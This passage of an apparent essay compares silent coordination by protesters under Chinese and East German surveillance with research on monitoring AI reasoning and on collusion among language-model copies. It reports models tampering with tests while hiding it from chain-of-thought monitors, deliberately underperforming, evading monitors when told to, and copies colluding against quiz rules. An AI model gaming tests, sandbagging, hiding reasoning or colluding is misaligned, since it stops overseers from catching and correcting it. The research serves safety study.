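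The police also act in advance. Truex (2019), in *Focal Points, Dissident Calendars, and Preemptive Repression*, analysed detentions of Chinese dissidents between 1998 and 2014 and attributed more than 20% of them to such focal events alone. These detentions tended to be shorter and to involve fewer formal procedures, which Truex calls "catch-and-release". The police can hold people until the date has passed, then release them, without intercepting any messages. The focal dates were different in Tibet, so the police may need to know which dates matter to which group.

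The best evidence that this works comes from Steinhardt's *Defending Stability under Threat* (2021), a study of more than 3,100 protests in three Chinese megacities. Protests became less frequent before and during national focal events, the opposite of the Carters' result. The two studies covered different dates and places, which may partly explain the difference. The Carters studied anniversaries of democracy movements, and the police may be better prepared in the biggest cities than in a place like Hanzhong. A focal date could increase protest in the country as a whole while reducing it where the authorities are most worried.

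Steinhardt did not find that protest stopped during sensitive periods, and it increased when local political leaders met. Those meetings are also scheduled events, but they gather the officials whom people want to reach in one place. Threats can also keep people at home on dates they might otherwise use to coordinate protest. In *When Autocrats Threaten Citizens with Violence*, Carter and Carter (2021) found that threats in the state-run *Workers' Daily* substantially reduced protest. These threats clustered around the anniversaries of separatist movements in Tibet and Xinjiang.

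### Blank paper

The authorities could not prepare in the same way for the protests of November 2022, because an unexpected event set them off. On 24 November, a fire in an apartment building in Urumqi, in the Xinjiang region, killed at least ten people, and many blamed the government's strict Covid-19 restrictions. Thousands of people protested on the streets of Shanghai, Beijing and other cities, and some held up blank sheets of paper.

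Like the crowds in Leipzig, these protests revealed discontent that people had hidden. Chan (2023) argues that the protests, although brief, disproved the idea that the Chinese public broadly supported the Covid measures. An unexpected disaster can therefore bring people together without giving the police weeks to make arrests. But Steinhardt found that protests in the three megacities also became less frequent after disruptive national events, so surprise does not protect people for long.

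The Chinese protesters used plenty of words as well as blank paper, so their protests are not a perfect example of coordination without words. Human Rights Watch's *The Legacy of the White Paper Protests* (2025) reports that they chanted "We want human rights" and "Down with the Communist Party". Xu (2024), in *Affective Aesthetics*, describes homemade placards with well-known historical quotations in red paint. Newswise's *Blank pieces of paper at Chinese protests actually say a lot* quotes a political scientist who described the blank paper as "saying something without saying anything". A filter that searches for banned phrases will find none on an empty page, but the police could understand the signal as easily as anybody else.

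On 13 October, a man in construction clothes had hung two banners with political demands from Sitong Bridge in Beijing. *Scenes of Insurrection* interprets many of the later protests as tacit tributes to him. People who had heard of the banners could refer to them without repeating the demands, so an explicit message created a precedent for less explicit ones.

One disadvantage of a symbol with no text is that the people using it can't tell from it what they are agreeing to. *What Were the True Demands of the “Blank Paper” Protests?* (2025), a master's thesis at Duke University, argues that most protesters wanted practical changes to the Covid rules rather than the overthrow of the system. The chants against the Communist Party show that some wanted more. A blank page let both groups protest together, but it could not help them agree on a common programme.

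China abandoned its zero-Covid policy in December. Many foreign news organisations linked the decision to the protests, according to The SAIS Observer's *White paper movement in China* (2023), but the timing alone doesn't prove that the protests caused it. Using blank paper did not keep every protester out of prison. Three years later, Chinese Human Rights Defenders' *China’s ‘White Paper’ Protests* (2025) still called for the release of jailed protesters, including Chen Pinlin, Yashar Shohret and Zeng Yuxuan.

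### The protests that never happened

Famous protests are a poor sample of what happens under surveillance. Göbel and Steinhardt compared sources for 3,107 protests in the three megacities between 2014 and 2016, and found that social media captured 115 times as many as English-language international news. A reader who relied on that news would have heard of no more than about 27 of them. International coverage is also skewed towards large or violent protests, so the few it includes are unusual.

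Researchers can partly correct for this by counting small protests. Freedom House, an American organisation that monitors political freedom, logged 6,400 cases of dissent in China in two years. But no database can record the person who thought about going to a square on 4 June, guessed that nobody else would be there, and stayed at home. If surveillance mainly suppresses coordination, most of its effect will consist of decisions like this one, which historians can only guess at.

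In Leipzig, prayers were held at the same church every Monday for most of the 1980s, but on hundreds of those Mondays no mass demonstration followed. A good focal point was evidently not enough to overcome the Stasi. Much else had to change first, including the arrival of people who wanted the state to expel them. An account that starts in September 1989 omits those earlier years and makes silent coordination look far more powerful than it had been until then.

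A crowd can coordinate successfully and still lose. Several hundred thousand people demonstrated in Beijing in the spring of 1989. The Carters put the number of people who had been killed by 4 June at about 2,000, most of them local residents. The security forces facing the Leipzig demonstrators on 9 October were also ready for violence, but the demonstrators got home safely because local leaders decided against it. Citizen Power Initiatives for China, a campaign group, writes that China has not had a comparable movement since.

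## Models whose written reasoning is watched or graded

Protesters under surveillance keep quiet because they expect to suffer for speaking. A language model can stop writing about something simply because training has penalised mentions of it. Reading a model's written reasoning does not by itself change the model's weights. People often discuss reading and grading together, but the best evidence that pressure can make a model stop mentioning a behaviour while continuing it comes from grading.

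### What a penalty does

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, each attempt gets a score, and training makes high-scoring kinds of attempt more common. A penalty for writing about cheating lowers the score of attempts where the model mentions cheating in its reasoning, but not of attempts where it cheats without mentioning it.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model earns 1 point when a program it was asked to repair passes some tests. Honest attempts succeed 30% of the time, and tampering with the tests always works. Before training, 60 of every 100 attempts are honest. In 38, the model cheats and mentions it in its written reasoning, and in the other 2 it cheats without mentioning it. Developers then subtract 1 point whenever a monitor finds cheating in the reasoning. An honest attempt now earns 0.3 points on average, a cheat that the model mentions earns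 0, and a cheat that it doesn't mention earns 1.

In a simple model of training, each strategy's share is proportional to its starting share times e^(β*r*), where *r* is its average reward and β is the amount of training. The table uses β = 2 for short training and β = 6 for long training.

| Training | Honest | Cheats that the notes mention | Cheats that the notes omit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 38% | 2% |
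| Short, no penalty | 27% | 69% | 4% |
| Long, no penalty | 2% | 93% | 5% |
| Short, with penalty | 67% | 23% | 9% |
| Long, with penalty | 30% | 3% | 67% |

After short training with the penalty, the model cheats less than it did at the start and still mentions most of its cheating in its notes. After long training, it cheats 70% of the time, compared with the 98% it would have reached without the penalty, but it mentions fewer than one cheat in twenty.

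All of this comes from the two attempts in the original hundred in which the model cheated without writing about it. If it could not cheat silently, long training with the penalty would leave about 90% of its attempts honest. So the same penalty can displace a behaviour or suppress it, depending on whether the model could already do it silently.

### OpenAI's experiment

In March 2025, *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, by Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, reported two experiments at OpenAI that made the worry about grading much more concrete. The first involved reading the model's reasoning without grading it. While OpenAI was training its most advanced model at the time on programming tasks, the model found two tricks that worked on almost all of them. One ended the program before all the tests had run, and the other made the tests skip themselves.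 The researchers could find both afterwards with a simple text search, so they knew what a monitor should have caught.

Their monitor was GPT-4o, an older and weaker model. It caught 60% of these cheats when it saw only the actions and final outputs, and 95% when it could also read the chain of thought. False alarms were only slightly more common with the chain of thought.

For the second experiment, the researchers trained a less advanced model on tasks that made cheating easy. The model could edit the tests, although its instructions prohibited this. The researchers counted an attempt as cheating if the program passed every test but failed at least one after they undid the model's changes to the tests. This time, the monitor read only the chain of thought.

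Without a penalty, the model cheated more as training went on, and it described the cheating so openly in its notes that by halfway through, the monitor caught nearly every case. The researchers then trained another version that earned its reward only if the program passed the tests and the monitor found no cheating. This version wrote more genuine solutions and cheated less, but its cheating rate was still significant, and the monitor caught almost none of it. In one typical case, the model discussed a few possible fixes and some files worth checking in its notes, then rewrote a test so that it would pass.

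For cheating, the three questions have unusually clear answers here. The model continued to cheat without writing about it, though it cheated less. The version trained without a penalty shows that the model would otherwise have kept writing openly about cheating. None of the human cases has such a good comparison.

Baker and colleagues point out an important weakness in the experiment. Such crude cheating escaped detection only because the monitor could not see the model's actions. More complicated cheats may be harder for a model to carry out without writing about them.

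They also found that early in training, the penalty had only benefits. A developer who wanted to stop at that point would need a separate count of the cheating to identify it, as the researchers had. Most real tasks have no such count, so when a monitor stops finding anything, the developer can't tell from the monitor whether the model has become honest or its written reasoning has become uninformative.

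The boundary between reading and grading isn't perfectly sharp either. A developer can leave the weights unchanged and use the monitor to reject suspicious attempts until one passes. The model learns nothing from this, but any cheating that gets through will be the kind the monitor misses. OpenAI had also used its monitor's findings to decide which flaws in the training tasks to fix. Exploiting the flaws the monitor missed still earned reward, so training could gradually favour it. Baker and colleagues considered this a very small pressure and had no evidence that it had any effect.

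### When training spoils the text

Other researchers put similar pressure on models and found that the notes stayed readable. In *Predicting when RL training breaks chain of thought*, Kaufmann, Lindner and colleagues (2026) propose a way to predict, before training starts, whether this will happen. They divide the reward into a part that depends on the final output and a part that depends on the text of the notes, then check whether one honest set of notes could earn both.

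- If no honest description of the winning strategy can score well, the two parts are **in conflict**. A reward for tampering combined with a penalty for mentioning it is a clear case.
- If the text requirement has nothing to do with the strategy, they are **orthogonal**. A model that has to write in capitals can still announce in capitals that it will cheat.
- If writing good notes also produces better answers, they are **aligned**. This can happen when developers reward sound steps in an argument.

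Kaufmann and colleagues tested these predictions on two tasks, one with hidden flaws in code and one with a sequence of coin flips. Monitorability fell sharply when the rewards conflicted and stayed high in the other two cases. In the coin task, the model had to track the flips to work out the final state, and the conflicting reward was a penalty for length. The model began using abbreviations that no longer showed clearly what it was tracking. The penalty didn't target any particular content, so a developer who only wants shorter and cheaper reasoning could cause the same loss of monitorability.

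Models were also much harder to train on the conflicting rewards. They start with a strong tendency to write down what they are working out, and it takes a lot of pressure to overcome it. This probably explains why the notes survived in some of the earlier experiments.

The framework also suggests that a developer can remove the conflict by fixing the tests so that tampering with them earns nothing. An honest solution with honest notes then gets the highest score, and the penalty no longer pushes the model to write notes that don't match its behaviour. But the developer must first find the flaw in the tests, which is often why they needed the monitor.

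Baker and colleagues had proposed grading only a model's output, not its notes. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, found that this can still make the notes less revealing, in two ways. First, a model that learns to produce safe-looking outputs may start to write safe-looking notes too. Second, because each piece of text affects what comes next, safe-looking notes can make a safe-looking output more likely, so training reinforces the notes along with the output. The paper also proposes a remedy for each problem.

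In *Monitoring Monitorability*, which OpenAI published in December 2025, Guan, Wang and colleagues built tests to measure how much harm ordinary training does in practice. Some tests add a hint to a question and check whether a monitor can tell that the hint changed the answer. Others use maths problems with only a few possible methods, or programming tasks that nobody can complete honestly, so any success must involve cheating.

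They score a monitor by multiplying the share of real cases it catches by the share of innocent cases it clears. A monitor that catches 80% and clears 90% scores 0.72, and one that flags cases at random half the time scores 0.25 on average. Plain accuracy would be misleading because, if a model cheats in 1% of its attempts, a monitor that never flags anything is 99% accurate, yet it scores zero on this measure because it catches no real cases.

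Guan and colleagues found that longer written reasoning was generally easier to monitor. They also found that reinforcement learning had not materially reduced monitorability, even in the largest models of the time. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju, 2026) examined reports that monitorability can improve in the early stages of this training, and found that the improvement depends strongly on the training data, including its diversity.

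Some of the damage also seems reversible. *Monitorability Is Trainable* adds a stage of training that rewards a model for notes that make its output easier to predict. The method doesn't use a monitor, so it gives the model no practice at getting past one. It improved monitorability in all three damaged models the researchers tried, including one that had previously been trained against a monitor.

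### Does knowing about the reader matter?

In 2025, Korbak and colleagues left open whether a model would hide its reasoning merely because it knew about a monitor. In March 2026, OpenAI reported that telling models about monitoring made them slightly better at following instructions about how to write their notes. This improvement in ability doesn't show that the models would use it to hide anything.

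The most direct test is in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), released with the model in September. OpenAI told Astra to break into an isolated storage system set up as a trap, because Astra rarely did so without instructions. When the prompt did not mention a monitor, a monitor reading Astra's notes caught every successful attack. When OpenAI added a message saying that a monitor was reading the notes, without asking Astra to evade it, the monitor caught substantially fewer attacks. Astra wrote much less, and at the highest reasoning settings it wrote no notes at all during some successful attacks.

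This is the best evidence so far that monitoring can make a model write less even when nobody penalises its notes during the test. But the message also told Astra that the monitor could not see its actions, which a model would not normally know. A monitor that could see both the notes and the actions still caught every attack. The test counted only attacks that succeeded, so it can't show whether the message made attacks rarer.

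In another test, OpenAI told Astra to deliberately do badly on an exam about dangerous knowledge. Adding a sentence about monitoring made no clear difference to how often the monitor detected this. So the effect of knowing about monitoring varies with the task.

*Astra is hard to monitor* interprets the shorter notes as a sign that Astra knows when it is doing something wrong. Spillover from output training could also explain them. Training has long rewarded the model for giving readers text that looks safe, and the message tells it that its notes have a reader. The experiment can't separate these explanations because both would lead to the same short notes.

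A model may also expect its reasoning to be read without being told that it will be. *Astra is hard to monitor* points out that the text used to train new models may now contain many examples of AI companies reading chains of thought. *Monitorability Is Trainable* includes one model whose notes became less monitorable after training on synthetic documents. If later models assume that somebody is always reading their reasoning, researchers will find it hard to create an unmonitored condition for comparison.

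### Control over the notes

A model that writes less reasoning when it is monitored must be able to leave things out and still do the task. OpenAI's March 2026 study measured a simpler form of this ability, chain-of-thought controllability, by giving models ordinary questions along with instructions about how to write their reasoning. For example, a model might have to solve a science problem while using only lowercase letters in its reasoning, or while avoiding certain words relevant to the problem.

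The 13 models in the study rarely followed instructions about how to write their reasoning, with success rates between 0.1% and 15.4%. They often wrote that they were breaking the instruction and then kept breaking it. Larger models did somewhat better, but all of them did worse when they reasoned for longer. In one small open model, reinforcement learning on maths made this ability more than ten times weaker. OpenAI concluded that models' ability to control their reasoning was unlikely to be a major risk to monitoring at the time.

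Six months later, the results had changed considerably. Long notes are harder to control than short ones, so the system card compares notes of similar length, 750 to 1,250 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word).

| Model | Notes that followed the instruction |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 1.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 60.9% |

Astra could write out a physics calculation while alternating between capital and small letters. When told not to think about a history question, it filled its notes with descriptions of sunlight on a wooden desk and still answered correctly. The UK AI Security Institute found a similar increase in its own test, from 48% for Sol to 93% for Astra.

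These instructions are harmless, so OpenAI also tested whether Astra could get past monitors when told to. When OpenAI told Astra to evade detection in the exam on dangerous knowledge, a monitor of the notes caught fewer than 11% of its deliberate mistakes, compared with nearly all of Sol's. Looking at the actions as well would not have helped much here. The first layer of OpenAI's regular monitoring system missed almost all the deliberate mistakes by both models, because a deliberate wrong answer looks like any other wrong answer.

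Astra was, however, much better than Sol at sabotaging a simulated company system without alerting a monitor that read its notes. But Astra almost never got past a specialised monitor that could see everything Astra wrote and did.

Astra also failed to hide its work when the secret task required a lot of reasoning. OpenAI gave it maths problems that it could solve only by writing between 1,000 and 32,000 tokens, and told it to solve them secretly while doing ordinary programming. Astra got answers, but a monitor with access to everything always noticed the maths. OpenAI takes this as evidence that Astra cannot hide the reasoning it needs inside text that seems to be about something else, and that evasion may be mostly limited to tasks that need little written reasoning.

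*Astra is hard to monitor* objects that notes can help with a forbidden plan without containing anything suspicious. For example, someone plotting a revolution can write train times in a notebook that the secret police will read, as long as they don't mention the revolution. The objection is fair, and the maths test doesn't answer it, because the monitor in that test looked for any irrelevant maths. A real monitor has to decide which relevant-looking notes serve a bad purpose.

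Astra was also harder to monitor when nobody asked it to hide anything. Its notes were shorter and more often left out the evidence a monitor would need. Most of the gap disappeared when OpenAI compared notes of similar length, but on some tasks Astra still gave reasons that seemed independent of a hint that had influenced its answer. Monitors that saw only actions did better with Astra than with Sol. On one task, this was because Astra hid confidential figures more clumsily.

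### Recurrent depth and the argument about causes

After Astra's release, much of the public argument was about recurrent depth. An ordinary language model passes each token through a stack of layers once and then produces the next token. With recurrent depth, the model runs some of those layers more than once before producing the next token. A model that has 100 layers and repeats 40 of them once does 140 steps of computation per token instead of 100, and the extra steps produce no text.

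*Astra is hard to monitor* quotes the podcast host Rob Wiblin, who accused OpenAI of staying competitive by "burning down" the only meaningful safety assurance available. Pachocki replied that the depth of Astra's computation was within a factor of two of GPT-4's, which makes the technique itself look less dramatic. A model that writes can build each step on everything it has written before. At 100 layers per token, 1,000 tokens of notes allow up to 100,000 sequential steps, so doubling the depth replaces very little of what writing provides.

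But depth is only a rough guide to what a model can do silently, since a better model may do more in the same number of steps. The UK AI Security Institute measured silent ability with competition maths problems that models had to answer without writing any reasoning. Astra's time horizon, the length of problem it could solve about half the time, was 30.9 minutes, while Sol's was 3.6 minutes. The institute warned that some of the problems may have been in Astra's training data, which would inflate its result.

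OpenAI researcher Tomek Korbak attributed the fall in monitorability to a jump in intelligence rather than to the architecture or to grading the notes. *Astra is hard to monitor* says that greater capability explains much of the fall, but probably not all of it. The drop was larger than earlier trends suggested. Controllability had also increased as OpenAI did more reinforcement learning, although the March study had found the opposite in a small model.

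OpenAI's study of November 2026 partly resolves this. Pachocki and colleagues examined two indirect measures of monitorability: how much a model can do without a chain of thought, and how well it can control one. The first improved with some changes to the architecture and as the base model (the model before it learns to reason at length) got better at predicting text. Researchers measure that skill by perplexity, where lower is better. A model with a perplexity of 8 is, on average, as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among eight equally likely ones.

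Reinforcement learning can increase controllability, but it reduced it in the small maths model, which suggests that the effect depends on what the training rewards or on the model. Neither measure is the same as monitorability, but the researchers concluded from the two together that models will become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as they become more intelligent.

The finding about perplexity is more troubling for developers, because every AI company tries to make its base models better at predicting text. draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, gathers further evidence for the link between perplexity and monitorability, and asks all the leading companies to publish how it appears in their own models. If the link holds, written reasoning will become less informative even at a company that never grades it and never tells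 a model about a monitor. Pachocki (2026), in *An Alien Mind*, acknowledged that "our ability to rely on CoT [chain-of-thought] monitoring is progressively diminishing".

### From one model to several

These experiments measured what one model wrote about its own behaviour and did not test whether several models could agree on something. They still make parts of the argument about groups more plausible. Grading can cause a model's written reasoning to diverge from its behaviour, and a message about a monitor can do the same in at least one situation. Models have also become much better at leaving things out of their notes. Rewards that favour a joint plan but penalise notes about it conflict in the sense Kaufmann and colleagues describe, so we should expect the plan to start disappearing from the notes.

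Baker's model was acting alone, though, so it could still tamper after it stopped writing about the tampering. When two agents exchange messages, one may depend on what the other writes, and if the plan disappears from the message, neither the monitor nor the partner can read it. Private notes are closer to the single-model experiments because no partner reads them, but each agent must then guess what the other will do.

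Using the invented numbers from earlier, suppose two agents are rewarded for cheating only if they choose the same loophole. If they match 30% of the time without talking, a silent attempt to cheat is worth no more than an honest one. Long training with the penalty on their text then leaves silent cheating at about 3% of attempts, so the penalty mostly suppresses coordination. If they match 90% of the time, silent cheating reaches about 52%, and the same penalty largely displaces coordination instead of suppressing it.

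This calculation also assumes a fixed matching rate. Training would probably raise the rate, because every successful match rewards the choice that both agents happened to make. The reward would then act as precedent does among people, and could build up a convention that no message ever stated. Experiments with several agents could test this by comparing the number of joint successes with and without the penalty.

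The single-model results don't measure the matching rate. Astra's ability to solve hard maths problems without writing out its reasoning may not carry over to guessing another agent's choice, where the only correct answer is whatever the other agent chooses. A decline in monitorability may also matter less for simple focal points, which need little written reasoning, than for joint plans that each agent has to work out.

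Baker and colleagues mention one situation involving more than one model. If training makes a model's notes unreadable to people, another copy of the same model might still understand them and could serve as the monitor. Developers would then have to rule out collusion between the model and its copy.

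## Copies of a model that choose alike without talking

Researchers have measured how often language models choose the same answer without communicating, using the kinds of games that Schelling gave to people. Copies of one model match very often, though much of the time they would have given the same answer even with no partner to match.

### Games with two players

*Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) compared more than 20 models with people on 28 multiple-choice questions. The human answers came from an older experiment in Amsterdam and Nottingham, in which participants picked any option, guessed what a partner would pick, or tried to match a partner. The score is the chance that two randomly chosen players give the same answer, multiplied by the number of options, so players who choose at random score about 1.

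The models beat people when they only had to pick, but their lead narrowed when they had to guess or match. They did about as well as people on the Amsterdam questions but clearly worse on the Nottingham ones, where they tended to choose options that were central in some way, while people used a wider range of cues. Asking the models for the option most culturally relevant to humans raised them to the human level or above, but asking for the most salient option hardly helped.

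More reasoning didn't help either. One model, GPT-oss-120B, often wrote a long justification and then chose the first option on the list. This rule worked poorly in the experiment because the researchers had shuffled the options. But it would work very well for copies given identical instructions, because they would see the same list in the same order. The main results also pool seven models from three families, and scores rose substantially when all the players came from one family.

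Aharon and colleagues also tested a game in which the players' interests differ. Two players divide up disks on a board. A player gets a disk only if both agree who should have it, and both lose a fifth of its value if they disagree. Crawford and colleagues found that people do badly at silent matching when their interests differ even slightly. Paired with recorded human choices, GPT-oss-120B did about as well as a simple program that gives each disk to the nearer player. A conflict of interest may therefore be less of an obstacle for models when the situation offers an obvious way to share.

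### Alike, or trying to match?

Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, extended the method of Mehta and her colleagues to distinguish deliberate matching from answers that merely happen to be alike. They asked 16 models and 301 people in the United States to name, for example, a city, a colour or a positive number. Some only had to give a valid answer, some had to give the same answer as a partner, and some had to give a different one.

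| Players | Same answer with no reason to match | Same answer when matching pays | Same answer when differing pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 14% | 31% | 4% |
| Two copies of one model | 58% | 72% | 27% |
| Two different models | 36% | 52% | 8% |

Copies of a model matched more than twice as often as people, mostly because the copies were alike. They agreed 58% of the time even when they had no reason to match. Having a reason added only 14 percentage points, compared with 17 for people, who started from a much lower level.

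The 14-point difference probably understates the incentive's effect. The instructions for matching told the models to think thoroughly, while the instructions for naming something did not. Ballestero and colleagues repeated the naming task with the instruction to think thoroughly added, using the 14 models still available, and agreement fell to 45%. The same 14 models averaged about 73% when rewarded for matching, so the incentive may raise agreement by nearly 30 points.

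Some answers also changed in ways that the models' similarity to each other can't explain. The models chose the number 1 in 6% of their answers when they could name any number and in 79% when they had to match. People switched from 7 to 1 in the same way in the 1994 experiment.

The averages hide large differences between models. Copies of a DeepSeek model with 70 billion parameters agreed 37% of the time without a reason to match and 74% with one, which looks like real tacit coordination. Copies of Claude 4 Sonnet agreed less often when they tried to match (79%) than when they didn't (89%). Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, agreed with itself 92% of the time with no incentive, 92% when matching was rewarded and 93% when differing was rewarded. Because Gemma's copies gave nearly the same answers whatever the instructions, the 92% agreement when matching was rewarded would, on its own,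 overstate how well they coordinated.

Copies were generally bad at choosing different answers from each other, though they could list plenty of valid ones. When Ballestero and colleagues had them write a long list and choose from it at random, two copies agreed only 12% of the time. But the copies didn't use this method unprompted, even though they lost the reward when they agreed.

The most useful result for a monitor is that models that had to match often wrote in their reasoning about which answer the other player would find obvious, or which one was unique. When a second model classified the texts, such reasoning was 68 points more common in these cases than when the models simply named something. So silent coordination can leave plenty of evidence in a chain of thought, at least when nobody has penalised it. Gemma is again the exception. It is not a reasoning model, and its text contained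 no sentences about salience, obscurity or randomness.

### Partners from another company

Copies of a model have an obvious advantage over strangers when coordinating. In *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026) tested models with partners they had no history with, using small games including one called Cat & Dog. Alice sees a cat or a dog and has to let Bob know which it is. She can switch a light on or off without losing points, or remove a wall so that Bob sees the animal, in which case the pair loses 5 points. The pair gains 10 points if Bob guesses correctly and loses 10 if he doesn't. Either player can also quit for a small reward.

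The light is useful only if both players read it the same way. If they do with probability *q* and Bob always guesses, the light is worth 10*q* − 10(1 − *q*), or 20*q* − 10. Removing the wall is worth 10 − 5 = 5, so the light is the better choice only when *q* is above 75%, and two strangers have no reason to be that confident.

The models were often overconfident. In one game, Gemini 3 Pro, playing Alice, wrote that there was no inherent reason to prefer either meaning, then decided that a lit lamp would usually mean the cat. GPT-5.2, playing Bob, called the opposite reading the "natural convention". Gemini used its own convention consistently, so it played well with itself. Two smaller models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B, nearly always removed the wall.

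Hayler and colleagues then told the models that they were playing with an identical copy, which should have made a private convention safer, but they played worse. As Alice, GPT-5.2 removed the wall about 5% of the time, down from about 75%. Instead, it always switched the light on, whichever animal it saw, which gave Bob no information. In the naming games of Ballestero and colleagues, the same kind of hint raised matching by less than two points. Copies evidently don't need to be told that they are copies in order to match, and may not be able to use that information when they have it.

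Capability had a mixed effect in Cat & Dog, and newer models have since done far better on harder games. In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents up to two hours to write a program that plays a cooperative game, test it against itself and improve it. They asked the agents for programs that would work with unfamiliar partners. In one version of the card game Yokai, programs by GPT-6 Astra scored 7.5 with themselves and 7.3 with programs from other runs. An older training method also scored 7.5 with itself, but only 1.6 with partners from other runs. Programs by Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 also worked well together, though weaker models' programs did worse.

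These games are easier than naming a city blind in one respect, because players can watch each other's moves and adjust. The agents also had to log the idea behind each change, and anyone could read their code. Still, the best models can now find strategies that don't depend on an arbitrary convention, even when their partner is another company's model, so it would be unwise to assume that only copies can coordinate silently.

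### A quiz with a forbidden shortcut

Nothing in these games was against the rules, but in the wiki quiz by Tan and colleagues, copies can cheat by matching each other's choices. The quiz is a small imitation of a real wiki that AI agents used as a message board in 2026.

All the copies take the same four-question quiz at the same time, one question per round. Each question asks what share of workers in a particular US state have construction jobs. The game generates the answers at random, so the copies can't have learned them in training. Half of the copies have private notes with the answers to questions 1 and 3, and the other half have the answers to questions 2 and 4. In each round, the copies with the answer are called holders and the copies that need it are called seekers.

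In each round, each copy can add text to one wiki page and then read one page before it answers the question. The wiki can't be searched or browsed, so a seeker can find the answer only by typing the exact title of the page where a holder posted it. The instructions forbid sharing answers or using anyone else's. The copies are told that anyone taking the quiz can edit the wiki, but not that the other players are copies of the same model.

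Each seeker has one chance to collude per round. It colludes if it reads a page where another copy has written the answer and then gives that answer. The collusion rate is the share of chances in which this happens. With four copies, there are two seekers in each of four rounds, or eight chances, so two successes make a rate of 25%. Counting the games with any collusion would exaggerate the effect of group size, because larger groups have more chances. With 16 copies of Qwen3-8B, 99% of games had at least one success.

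| Model | 2 copies | 16 copies | 128 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 24% | 38% | 46% |
| Qwen3-8B | 21% | 58% | 87% |
| Qwen3-14B | 7% | 22% | 42% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0% | 3% | 13% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 34% | 73% | 93% |
| Average | 17% | 39% | 56% |

Every model colluded more in larger groups. For groups of up to 16, this requires almost no change in how each copy behaves. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 60% of seekers look under one popular title, each holder has a 40% chance of posting there, and the other seekers look where nobody posts. With two copies there is one holder, and the collusion rate is 0.6 × 0.4, or 24%. With 16 copies there are eight holders, and the chance that at least one posts under the popular title is 1 − 0.6⁸, or about 98%. The collusion rate rises to 59%, similar to the rise for Qwen3-8B.

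The differences between the models come largely from how often they posted. Holders posted their answer in 86–96% of rounds for the two smallest Qwen models, 40–46% for Qwen3-14B and 3–7% for Qwen3-32B. Qwen3-4B posted frequently but often did not use the answers it found.

### Why mixed groups collude less

The chance that two copies choose the same title depends on how often the model chooses each one. If the model chooses a particular title with probability *p*, two copies choosing independently will both choose it with probability *p*². They can't match on two titles at once, so the total chance of a match is the sum of *p*² over all titles. The heads-or-tails calculation for Schelling's players used the same formula with two options.

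Ignoring the name of the state, Gemma used only two titles in the first round. "Construction Employment Share" made up 76.4% of its choices and "Construction Share" 23.6%, so two Gemma copies match with probability 0.764² + 0.236², or 0.64. Qwen3-8B spread its choices over more titles, and its most common one, "construction occupation share", made up 51.3%. Two Qwen3-8B copies match with a probability of only 0.30, including 0.26 from both choosing that title.

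For one copy of each model, the formula multiplies the two models' shares of each title and adds the products. Gemma never used Qwen's favourite title, and the models had only two titles in common. Gemma's favourite made up 76.4% of its own choices and 3.5% of Qwen's, while the other shared title made up 23.6% of Gemma's choices and 11.6% of Qwen's. The chance of a match is therefore 0.764 × 0.035 + 0.236 × 0.116, or 0.054. Both models described the same statistic in sensible English, but the wiki needs the exact title, including capital letters.

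In a group with equal numbers of Qwen and Gemma copies, two copies drawn at random are both Qwen a quarter of the time, both Gemma a quarter of the time, and one of each half the time. The chance that they match is 0.25 × 0.30 + 0.25 × 0.64 + 0.5 × 0.054, or 0.26, well below the average of 0.47 for the two unmixed groups.

Some shortfall is unavoidable unless the models have identical habits. If *x* is Gemma's share of the group, the shortfall is *x*(1 − *x*) × (0.30 + 0.64 − 2 × 0.054). The last bracket is the sum of *p*² + *q*² − 2*pq* over all titles, where *p* is the share of Qwen's choices that go to a title and *q* is the same share for Gemma. This equals the sum of (*p* − *q*)², which is positive unless *p* and *q* are equal for every title.

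Tan and colleagues tested 11 mixtures of these two models, and all of them colluded less than the weighted average of the unmixed groups. The gap was 15 percentage points for two copies of each model but only 6 for eight of each, because a seeker needs only one of the larger group's holders to have chosen its title. Each model's copies behaved much like a separate, smaller group. In a group with four copies of each, Qwen's seekers colluded 40% of the time, compared with 37% for four Qwen copies alone.

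Mixing models is therefore a fairly weak defence. A group of eight Gemma and eight Qwen copies colluded at 60% of opportunities, compared with 73% for 16 Gemma copies and 58% for 16 Qwen copies. Small changes to the instructions also affect which title stands out. Removing one irrelevant state from the notes raised the share of Qwen copies choosing the most common title from 47% to 62%, so giving each copy slightly different notes might make matching harder.

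### When copies learn from each other

If copies of a model act independently, researchers can predict what a large group will do from what two copies do. Tan and colleagues measured how often a holder in a pair posted under the title a seeker would read, how often copies posted made-up answers, and how often seekers used what they found. For groups of 4, 8 and 16 copies, the predicted collusion rate differed from the actual rate by a median of 2 points.

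The predictions were too low for most of the larger groups. With 64 and 128 copies, they missed by a median of 7 points, mostly because pages in a large group contain notes from many other copies, and those notes set a precedent. Gemma's copies became more willing to post. Those that first had an answer to share in round 2 posted it 38% of the time if the page they read in round 1 had 16 to 31 notes, and 68% of the time if it had 32 to 63.

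Group size could have explained this, so the researchers copied a real page from a 64-copy game into games with only two copies. Posting rose from 20% to 63%, close to the 67% in the large group. The copies weren't simply returning a favour, since a copy posted 42% of the time when the notes gave the answer it had needed in round 1, and 65% of the time when they were about another state and so useless to it. Gemma seems to have treated the notes as a sign of what participants do.

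Qwen3-8B responded differently. When copies worked in pairs, 72 of them read a page in round 1 that had no notes except their own, and 23 of those later gave up on the wiki and guessed. None of the 28 that found another copy's note gave up. In large groups, few pages lack notes from other copies, so fewer copies give up. Adjusting for this raises the prediction for 128 copies from 75% to 86%, which is almost exactly the measured rate.

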